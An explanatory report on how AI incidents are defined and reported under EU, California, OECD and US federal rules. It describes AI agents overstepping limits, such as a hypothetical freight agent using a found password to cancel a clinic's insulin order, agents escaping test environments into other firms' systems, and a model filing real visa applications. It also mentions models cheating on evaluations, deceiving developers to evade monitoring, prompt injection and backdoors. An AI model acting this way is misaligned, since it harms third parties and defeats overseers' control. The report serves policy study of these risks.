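# Incident reporting by AI providers and how government agencies use incidents to change safety procedures

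## What incident reporting is for and how it works

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. The system may malfunction, a person may misuse it, or it may act outside its instructions. Incident reporting means telling somebody responsible for safety, usually a government agency, about the event so that the people involved can limit the damage and learn why it happened. Airlines, hospitals, drug makers and nuclear plants have reported their accidents for decades, but AI companies started later. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI (systems such as large language models that serve many different uses), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws.

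### One incident, from the event to the new rule

An invented case shows the steps in incident reporting. A freight company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself through other software, to rearrange its deliveries. The company that developed and sells the agent is the *provider*, and the freight company, which uses it in its own work, is the *deployer*. The agent needs a loading slot that it has no permission to book. It finds an old administrator password in a shared folder, logs in to a warehouse firm's computers and cancels forty orders, including a clinic's insulin, to free the slot. Nobody instructed the agent to use the password or cancel the orders.

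The warehouse firm learns of the event the next morning, when the clinic calls. The firm traces the cancellations to the freight company's account. The freight company finds the agent's actions in its logs and alerts the provider. The provider's monitoring software had raised no alarm because each command looked ordinary by itself.

The provider then has to work out whether the event meets a *trigger*, the legal or agreed condition that makes an event reportable. If it does, the provider must notify the agency within a fixed time, the *reporting clock*, which usually starts at discovery. Because the provider will not know much when the deadline arrives, Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for severe incidents, in which the provider sends a short notice soon after discovery and may amend it as it investigates.

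*Containment*, the immediate action that stops an incident or limits its harm, must begin before the paperwork is finished. The provider blocks its agents at every customer from using passwords that the customer has not supplied, and the warehouse firm restores the orders. Investigators then carry out a *root-cause analysis* to find out why the incident happened and which safeguard failed. Suppose they find that training had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks regardless of how it did so, and that no test had included a stray password the agent could use. The provider then retrains the agent and adds such a test. These are *corrective measures*, changes made in response to an incident.

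At this point only the provider's own customers are safer, but other providers may well train their agents in much the same way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that models from different developers can share a vulnerability, and that researchers have used prompts that break one language model's safeguards to break those of many others. The last step therefore belongs to the agency, which can warn the other providers, write the new test into a standard or, where the law gives it the power, order every provider to run it.

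Real procedures divide the work differently. One proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), runs from a notice within 24 hours, through containment that an agency coordinates, to an investigation. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, has five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. (It speaks of "super intelligence", or SI, the name that US federal documents have used for AI in general since September 2026.)

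The guidance also defines two terms. In a *control incident*, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, as the freight agent did. A *near miss* is an event that creates a real risk of an incident but doesn't become one. If the old password had not worked on the warehouse firm's login page, the night's events would probably have counted as a near miss. For reportable events, European law uses the term "serious incident" and California law uses "critical safety incident", and the two terms cover different things.

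### What each party knows

The provider knows how it trained the model, which tests it ran and which safeguards it installed, and it can look for the same behaviour across all its customers. It knows much less about the effects of an agent's actions outside its own servers. Many companies that run AI systems monitor them, but according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) they cannot always see the effects further downstream.

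The more companies there are between a model's developer and its users, the less the developer can see of how the model is used. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) compares several arrangements. OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT, runs it and makes the application, so it can observe most of what happens. Duolingo, a language-learning company, built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. In this kind of arrangement, the application's maker receives the users' data, and both it and its users often expect privacy from the company running the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, so it becomes hard to collect information about use at any scale.

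The deployer knows what it asked the agent to do and which files and tools it let the agent use. An investigator needs this information as well as the developer's. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools, and says developers and deployers should keep this material for investigators.

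An *affected third party* is harmed by an AI system it neither made nor used. The warehouse firm was one, and so was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when OpenAI agents broke into it. Such a party may be the first to know of the harm without knowing that an AI system caused it, or whose system it was. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to set up a channel for reports from these parties. Such reports are useful even when a company has monitoring software. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents occurred in the companies' own services, and harm on a stranger's computers is presumably harder for a provider to notice.

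Government agencies start with less information about AI systems than the companies that build them. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues attribute this to regulators' small technical staffs, poor visibility into proprietary systems and the companies' claims of trade secrecy. They give the example of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who warned publicly in 2023 about biosecurity risks from advanced AI while the internal studies behind the warning stayed unpublished. Agencies also have far less money. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic alone.

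Incident reports narrow this gap. A company can choose what to discuss in a periodic self-assessment, but it has less choice when an event meets a reporting trigger. An agency that receives reports from every provider can also compare them, which no single provider can do.

Members of the public hold some of the information about AI incidents, but it is scattered. Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a technology's harms. Consumers rarely complain to the government, though. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, people with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. Volunteers have tried to collect incidents in public databases such as the AI Incident Database, whose entries include patrol robots that warded off homeless people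 and a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that these databases lack the investigators that aviation has. Without them, the databases can seldom establish why something went wrong.

### Why tests before release cannot do the same job

Incident reports are needed even when providers test their models before release, because a test covers a failure somebody thought of, under conditions the tester controls. Stein and colleagues add that risk also depends on who uses the model, for what and with which tools, and that new tools can extend a system's abilities in ways nobody predicted. Other companies also adapt models after release, and Gailmard and colleagues warn that this can weaken the safety features that the original developer tested.

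The title of their paper refers to known unknowns and unknown unknowns. How a model will behave in a sensitive setting is a known unknown, and a tester can at least try to find out. An unknown unknown is a capability or use that nobody foresaw, so no one can write a test for it. Bommasani and colleagues argue that if the rules define an incident by the harm done, an agency can learn of new dangers without having to list them in advance. What it learns can then improve the tests, as in the freight case, where the stray-password test exists only because of the incident.

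Incident reports can't replace testing because they arrive after the event, which is too late if the first event is a catastrophe. This is one reason to collect reports of near misses too. Reports are also hard to interpret alone. Forty complaints are a lot for a product with a thousand users but very few for one with a hundred million, so Stein and colleagues want governments to link incident data to data on how much people use each system and what they use it for.

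The distinction between before and after release has become less clear. The papers of 2024 and 2025 mostly discuss monitoring after deployment, but the federal guidance of October 2026 is about incidents during training and evaluation, when an agent may already have tools, network access and the ability to affect outsiders.

### Learning and accountability

An agency may want incident reports to learn what went wrong and prevent it from happening again, or to hold a company responsible for harm. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine US industries and concluded that systems with both aims are rare because the two aims call for opposite choices.

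| Design choice | If the aim is learning | If the aim is accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Often an agency that cannot punish | A regulator |
| Duty to report | Often voluntary | Usually mandatory for companies |
| Events | Near misses and minor incidents as well as harm | Mainly severe harm |
| Company's identity | Often withheld when findings circulate | Known to the regulator |
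| What follows | Shared findings and advice | Audits, orders or penalties |

A company that expects a fine has a strong reason to say as little as it can about the safeguard that failed, which is the detail other companies most need. This is why NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs US aviation's confidential reporting system. A system limited to severe harm would also miss most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

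Accountability can hinder learning, but it may also reduce harm. Wei and Heim also cite a study of US laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because the reporting requirement deterred careless practice. Voluntary systems depend on goodwill, and Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join one as readily as the airlines did, because developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details.

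A common answer is to run separate channels. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments for prevention, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. Bommasani and colleagues instead separate reports by who files them, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Neither arrangement fully resolves the problem at the last step of the cycle, when an agency tries to change what every provider does. The agency needs the candid technical accounts that companies give when reporting is meant for learning, but it may also need the legal power that makes companies less candid.

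### Whether the cycle closes

The case for a government role in incident reporting developed over about fourteen months. In April 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) listed greater visibility for regulators as one of three goals of reporting, along with awareness of risks and better safety practices at developers. The same year, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed an investigative safety board that would find the root causes of significant incidents and report them to companies and lawmakers.

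In October, Stein and colleagues argued that governments should take the lead because companies have little incentive to share what they see and outside researchers lack access. They also put unusual weight on what happens after an incident is reported. They found that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standardised corrective actions. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, links its monitoring to new warning labels or, in extreme cases, to withdrawing a drug.

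The California report was published in June 2025, after Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on how the state should govern generative AI. It says any reporting system must specify which events to report, what information to include, who reports and who receives the reports. It recommends starting with a narrow list of harms, because trivial reports had overwhelmed earlier systems elsewhere. It is more cautious than Stein and colleagues about the last step, suggesting that agencies might get authority to pass anonymised findings to other developers and that existing law might deal with many of the risks. It describes a reporting system as a starting point for regulation that doesn't necessarily place new requirements on anyone. It also warns about the cost of reading incident reports. Estimates for mandatory cyber-incident reports at CISA run to billions of dollars over ten years, though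 the report considers the benefits likely to be far larger.

The founding documents agree on notification but leave open how much should follow from it. The question is whether current laws and guidance complete the cycle, up to changed practice at every provider, or stop once the agency has been told. Sidhu and colleagues point out that collecting information does not in itself reduce risk, and Wei and Heim judged in 2025 that the later stages, from investigation to monitored improvements, were not yet mature in AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, still listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

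## What counts as a reportable incident

California's law would probably not require the provider to report the hypothetical freight agent's break-in, because nobody was physically harmed, but the federal guidance of October 2026 would count it as a control incident.

In July 2025, Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident, and there is still none. Some definitions require harm that has already happened, while others include harm that could plausibly happen. Under the federal guidance, an event counts as an incident if an AI agent escapes its operator's control, whatever the consequences. A March 2025 proposal would count any event that undermines what the provider has claimed about the system's safety.

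### Five definitions

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Indirectly" covers cases where a person acts on the system's output, such as a nurse who follows a wrong recommendation. For high-risk systems, meaning those in sensitive uses that the Act lists, Article 73 requires the provider to report once it has established that a causal link is reasonably likely. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

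The Act uses the same definition for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, but it fits models badly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems, which somebody has set up for particular uses. The Act treats a model, essentially a set of weights, as one component of such a system. Legislators did not adapt the definition when they added rules on models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. LawAI also thinks that "property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects, which would exclude many cyberattacks. The European Commission, which enforces the rules on models, has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, such as the copying of its weights out of a secure environment. A voluntary code of practice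 for model providers contains similar wording, but neither text binds the courts.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes an AI incident, which has caused harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly cause harm. A *serious* hazard could plausibly lead to a death, for example, or to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike the EU's list of harms, the OECD's names labour and intellectual property rights, and disruption that may exceed a community's capacity to cope. The OECD's definitions do not require anyone to report, but governments can adopt them, and the OECD uses them to sort news stories in its public monitor.

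The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

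A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

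Earlier versions of the bill were broader. An amendment limited certain categories to events that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This change matters beyond California because New York and Illinois define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident by an agent's significant uninstructed actions, whether or not they cause harm. It can happen while a company is developing, evaluating or using an agent, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. For example, the agent might move physical equipment, contact strangers or make payments without authority.

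Actions that an attacker causes do not count as control incidents. An attacker can hide commands in a web page that the agent will read (a *prompt injection*), or tamper with a model so that it misbehaves on a signal (a *backdoor*). The guidance classes what the agent then does as instructed. This separates control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, for which NIST already has a definition and procedures. The AI system causes the problem in a control incident, while a computer system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, such as when an uninstructed agent breaks into another company's systems. The separation makes sense for prevention, because closing an attacker's route does not stop an agent from misbehaving without instructions. It is harder to apply in the first hours, when an operator can see what the agent did but may not know whether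 somebody told it to.

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the claim-based definition in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. A provider would have to write a *national security case* before releasing a frontier system to the public. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unacceptable threat to national security. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case".

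### Three events under each definition

Three invented events show how much the definitions differ. In the first, AI triage software in an emergency department ranks a patient with a torn aorta as low priority. The nurse follows the ranking, and the patient dies in the waiting room. In the second, thieves copy the weights of an AI company's frontier model, and nobody sees any sign that they have used them. In the third, a user without cybersecurity training gets step-by-step coaching from a chatbot for an attack on an electricity substation, and the provider closes the account before the attack begins.

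| Definition | Depends on | Death after wrong triage | Stolen weights | Coaching for substation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | Harm done | Yes | Not on the Act's wording; yes on the Commission's reading | Probably not |
| OECD incident or hazard | Harm done or plausible | Yes, an incident | A hazard, if serious harm is plausible | Yes, a hazard |
| California critical safety incident | Mostly harm done | No | No | No |
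| US federal control incident | Loss of control | No | No | No |
| Ortega's proposal | A safety claim weakened | No | Depends on the claims | Yes |

The death is clearly a case of indirect causation under the EU definition, but the provider may not have to report it under the AI Act. If the triage software is legally a medical device, the Act requires notification only for breaches of fundamental rights, and the death falls under the separate rules for devices. In California, one death is far below SB 53's catastrophic threshold. A wrong ranking is also not a loss of control in any ordinary sense, although the law doesn't define that term. Ortega deliberately limits the definition to threats to national security, which excludes the death.

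SB 53 explicitly names the theft of weights, but this theft falls outside the law because nobody is hurt. The law also counts damage to intangible property, and a frontier model's weights might well be worth more than $1 billion, but the theft still doesn't qualify because the damage has to result from something the model does. Under the federal guidance, the theft is an ordinary cybersecurity incident. It would be a control incident if an agent had copied out its own weights without instruction.

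Under Ortega's definition, whether the theft counts as an incident depends on how the provider argued that its model was safe. The theft doesn't affect a claim that the model is incapable of helping with an attack. But it invalidates a claim that filters and monitoring would stop misuse, because thieves can run the model without them.

California's list might not have covered the substation case even if the coached user had blacked out a city. The law's cyberattack category applies to a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, and its category for expert-level help applies only to weapons of mass destruction. The federal definition also excludes the coaching, because the user asked for it. A government that relied on these two definitions would receive no report of any of the three events.

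### Reporting that a safety claim has failed

The national security case adapts the *safety case*, which engineers use to argue that a system is safe enough to operate. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones and supplies evidence for each. In an example that Ortega takes from earlier work on cyber risk, the broad claim is that a system poses no unacceptable cyber threat. A narrower claim is that the system cannot help a technical user who is not a cybersecurity expert to find and exploit vulnerabilities in a realistic setting. The evidence might be a *human uplift study*, which tests whether novices do better with the AI system than without it; if they do not, the narrower claim holds.

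Ortega also gives the substation example. The provider has claimed that its system cannot meaningfully help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and then finds a user receiving that help. Staff can see immediately that the claim was false and that they must report the event.

Ortega argues that this is faster than applying the OECD's definition of a serious hazard. That definition covers many kinds of harm, but an agency could easily limit the list to national security. The phrase "could plausibly" is a bigger problem. Suppose a provider learns that somebody will use its system to strengthen a denial-of-service attack on a water treatment plant, flooding a computer there with traffic. The staff on duty may have no expertise in cyberattacks or water systems, so they can't easily tell whether serious harm is plausible. With a national security case, experts do much of this thinking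 before release, when they have time. Ortega expects the agency to benefit too, because it would receive reports sooner and waste less effort on false alarms.

Nuclear regulation provides a model for defining reportable incidents. In 2024 an American plant had to report that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. The operators did not have to estimate how close they had come to disaster, because the regulator had set clear criteria in advance.

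An entry in the OECD's own monitor suggests that plausibility is hard to judge even without time pressure. *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) carries the label "AI hazard", but one of its news articles is classed as "complementary information" on the grounds that it involves no harm, near miss or plausible immediate harm.

The claim-based definition still requires judgement. Ortega admits that staff may sometimes struggle to apply it even when they have a finished case, and leaves open how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. In the substation example, the coaching refutes the claim outright, but most evidence will be weaker. A user may boast online of having got past the safeguards, or a researcher may publish an attack that works once in a thousand attempts. A literal reading of "weakens" would cover both, and the agency would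 get a great many reports. If the word means "disproves", the agency would hear of a problem only after a safeguard had plainly failed.

Whether an incident refutes a safety claim depends on how the claim is worded. Suppose 100 novices used the system in an uplift study and none managed the attack. With 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (roughly three divided by the number of people tested). If 10,000 novices later tried, as many as 300 might succeed without contradicting the study. A single success would refute the claim that the system *cannot* help novices, but it would hardly affect a claim that fewer than 3% of them succeed. An agency could reduce uncertainty about which incidents refute a claim by requiring numerical claims, though providers would then have an incentive to set the numbers high.

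A related problem, according to Ortega, is that a provider has fewer incidents to report if it makes fewer claims. One remedy in the paper is for the agency to review each case before release and require certain broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. If a novice then used the system to write and spread malware, this would weaken that claim even if the case had never mentioned malware. It would also weaken the claim that the provider had considered all the relevant risks.

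The remedy would probably stop providers from leaving out whole fields of danger, but it gives up part of the definition's main advantage. Whether one piece of malware shows an "unacceptable" cyber risk is the same kind of question as whether harm is "plausible", and the same unprepared staff would have to answer it at night. They can decide quickly only when the claims are narrow, and providers have reason to omit narrow claims. The definition would work best if the agency reviewed those claims too, but it would need technical staff and a legal role before release.

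LawAI's proposed amendments to SB 53 offer a simpler way to get quick decisions, by making certain observable events reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not they cause harm. Developers would have to report when an intruder reaches unreleased weights, when a model evades its controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, and when critical infrastructure is damaged or disrupted. This list resembles the nuclear regulator's and requires no safety case. It would cover the stolen weights if the model was unreleased, and the freight agent's break-in if the law covered the agent's developer. Because a list cannot anticipate everything, the amendments would also let the state add categories by regulation and require developers to report anything else they consider material to public safety, public health or national security.

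California may move in this direction. On 18 November, the state government recommended expanded incident reporting in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The new safety laws had not passed by early December, when *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that Governor Newsom planned an executive order to prepare agencies for them.

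### Near misses

People who call for reporting near misses define the term differently. Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. NIST, NSA and CISA define it as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Suppose an agent escapes from its test environment and reaches a stranger's server but does no damage. Wei and Heim would count this as a near miss, while the federal guidance would count it as a full incident. A near miss under the federal definition would be an earlier event, such as an escape attempt that failed only because a server happened to be offline.

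In September 2026, the research organisation GovAI recommended that mandatory reporting cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* bases this recommendation on the incidents of the preceding months, in which agents left their test environments and entered other companies' systems. Although several jurisdictions already required reporting, the public learned of these incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the victims. GovAI therefore concludes that the requirements have important gaps.

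That inference is not quite secure, because reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, so an agency may know of incidents that the public does not. GovAI's better evidence is a statement by California officials that the break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known of these events, did not meet the state's threshold.

Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies report only deaths and enormous losses, governments learn little they would not have known anyway. They also argue that reporting should not depend on whether an event shows increased catastrophic risk, because an agency often needs the report to find that out.

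However, a low threshold could produce a large number of reports. The federal guidance tells companies to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. A large developer runs many agents and could see harmless attempts to break the rules every day. If each attempt counted as a near miss, the few important reports would be hard to find. Filing all the reports would also leave companies less time for containment.

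Near misses are also hard to define, because the definition depends on something that did not happen. Two engineers can look at the same failed login and disagree about whether a break-in was "reasonably foreseeable". Companies tend to report everything if they face penalties for failing to report, and to read the definition narrowly if they fear embarrassment.

LawAI's proposals show how hard it is to find a usable threshold. For the EU, it would count near misses that indicate a material increase in the systemic risk a model poses. Yet it criticises a very similar test in SB 53, which makes the reporting of deception depend on "materially increased catastrophic risk", arguing that developers can't judge this with confidence.

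Arnold and Llerena would instead set different reporting requirements for different events. A broad range of events could require only a light report, perhaps anonymised and combined with others at regular intervals, while events in the narrow categories covered by today's laws could require more burdensome disclosures. This handles the volume of reports better than a single threshold does. For example, a company might include a blocked escape attempt in a quarterly count, and an agency could ask why if the count tripled. Companies would still need a shared definition of which attempts to count for their figures to be comparable.

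### Training, testing and internal use

Many rules for AI products take effect when a company releases the product, but a frontier model can do damage before then. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. Arnold and Llerena note that internal models are usually more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards, especially when testers want to see the full extent of a dangerous ability.

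A test of an AI model can affect outsiders even when it isn't a test of hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, none of which the department processed.

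The definitions treat the period before public release differently. The federal guidance specifically addresses training and evaluation. Ortega's proposal begins at public release, although he notes that providers could write national security cases earlier, which would cover internal use.

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access that is mainly for developing or evaluating it. That definition affects the reports a developer must publish with a new model, but incident reporting covers all of a developer's frontier models, and the developer must state whether internal use was involved. An internal event therefore counts in California, but only if it meets one of the four narrow descriptions. The computing threshold can also exclude internal models. LawAI expects that more efficient training will soon produce models that surpass today's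 best with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and it would require frontier developers to report incidents with any of their general-purpose models.

The EU's AI Act applies to models that a provider has placed on the EU market, but it is unclear whether it also applies to models that stay inside the company. According to LawAI, the Act may cover a whole event if one marketed model was involved, because an incident can be an indirect result of a model's involvement. The provider would then have to describe the internal models that were also involved. If only internal models were involved, the event might go unreported. LawAI would extend the reporting duty to internal models with a foreseeable and substantial impact within the EU, though it is unsure that the Act's text allows this.

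The main objection to counting events in tests is that developers would have a reason to test less, because tests exist to provoke failures and every failure would have to be reported. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar effect if reporting depends on a risk assessment and no rule sets how thorough the assessment must be, since a company could then avoid reports by skipping the assessment or doing it badly. LawAI would address this by requiring reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company can't avoid reporting by not looking.

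The definition of a control incident already resolves much of the objection. An agent that hacks a practice target on its tester's instructions has not caused a control incident, however alarming its skill, because it did what the test required. If the same agent leaves the test network and hacks a real company, it has broken the limits of the test, and the test's purpose is no reason to leave the event out. Under this definition, the case for including training, testing and internal use is strong. It is stronger than the case for including all near misses, because including them adds a limited set of events in which a control failed.

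### Who reports for models with published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, several parties may be responsible for what a copy does, or an agency may be unable to find anyone responsible. Ortega leaves the question for later research but suggests that the *host*, the company that runs the model on its servers for others, might notify the agency. A host can observe how people use the model but may know little about its training or original safety tests, and a copy run on a private computer has no host.

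SB 53 contains no exception for models with published weights. The original developer must report a critical safety incident involving its frontier model, but only after discovering the incident, and it is unlikely to discover one that happens on someone else's computer. A company that adapts a published model with a modest amount of computing would probably not be a frontier developer under the law, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, frontier-scale computing.

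Smaller models can also be dangerous. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a *worm* (a malicious program that spreads itself between devices) that could change its strategy as it spread. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below the frontier threshold.

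Matias and Zhang conclude that open models and agents urgently need incident reporting that does not rely on the developer. SB 53 provides a limited form of this by letting any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from frontier developers but does not have to review those from the public. A victim would also have to know that a frontier model was involved, so the usefulness of public reports depends partly on more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions back to the agent, which GovAI also recommends.

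## Who must report in the United States

No general US federal law requires an AI company to report an incident just because an AI system caused it. California has had such a law since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has adopted a similar framework. The federal government relies on older laws that protect investors and personal data, on voluntary guidance, and on a White House demand for immediate disclosure that probably has no legal force of its own.

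### Who has to report in California

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, distinguishes between developers by revenue. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The California law's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires "a frontier developer" to report incidents, whatever its revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, gives the same interpretation. Other summaries suggest that smaller frontier developers are not covered. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, describe the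 law as one for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that it covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Other duties depend on revenue. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

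Revenue also affects who can be fined, which may explain some of the confusion. SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident, but its penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. A start-up that has raised enough money to train a frontier model but earns little would have to report an incident, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

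The fine is modest even for large developers. A company just over the revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2% of its annual revenue per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum fine at $10 million, according to the Assembly committee.

### California's deadlines and what follows a report

Under California's statute, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In the Assembly committee's synopsis, the 15 days start at the incident itself. The difference is large when an agent's actions go unnoticed for months. For example, an Anthropic model submitted a visa application in May 2026, and the company discovered it in late September.

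If a developer learns that such an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services. The statute makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one, and in the committee's synopsis the emergency notice replaces the ordinary report. But both duties may still apply under the statute's wording, so a careful developer would send both reports.

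The emergency duty applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, so the duty mainly covers a danger that has hurt someone and may hurt others. In the earlier example of a chatbot that coaches a user for an attack on an electricity substation, lives might be at risk that same night. But the coaching is probably not a critical safety incident, so SB 53 would not require the provider to alert anyone.

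The report itself can be very short. The statute requires four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
- whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model

California requires notification but leaves the later steps of the reporting cycle mostly to the developer. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The reporting section doesn't require the developer to explain the cause, describe a corrective measure, or warn the people harmed.

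Members of the public can report through the same channel and must supply the same four items. The second item is hard for outsiders, because somebody whose computers an agent has damaged can describe the damage but can hardly explain why the event meets a definition that depends on the model's training and the developer's controls. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can also tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law's disclosure rules, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation. This gives the state some chance of learning about an incident that a developer has decided not to report.

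The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the governor, the Legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The reporting section sets no deadline for the office to review reports and no order of priority.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on putting SB 53 into practice, therefore treats triage, the sorting of incident information by urgency, as one of the early choices that will shape California's system for years. The others it names are which companies the law should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. The approach in the title trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to check what the companies claim.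 The report calls SB 53 a critical first step, but thinks California still has to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Its advice may carry some weight in Sacramento, since Michael Chen, one of its writers, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. (Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic.)

The threshold for mandatory reports is currently high, so the office will probably receive few of them. Its main sorting problem will probably be reports from the public, which could be numerous and hard to verify. If California adopts the broader reporting that the state government recommended in November, the office will have to sort more mandatory reports too. It might receive reports of a blocked escape attempt and a continuing break-in on the same day, and have to decide which to read first.

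### When a federal rule can replace California's

SB 53 lets developers avoid duplicate reports if the federal government creates a comparable system. California's Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text must set reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require any report to California. A developer then declares to the office that it intends to follow the federal text, and California treats the developer as compliant as long as it follows that text. If the federal text stops meeting the conditions, the office must revoke the designation.

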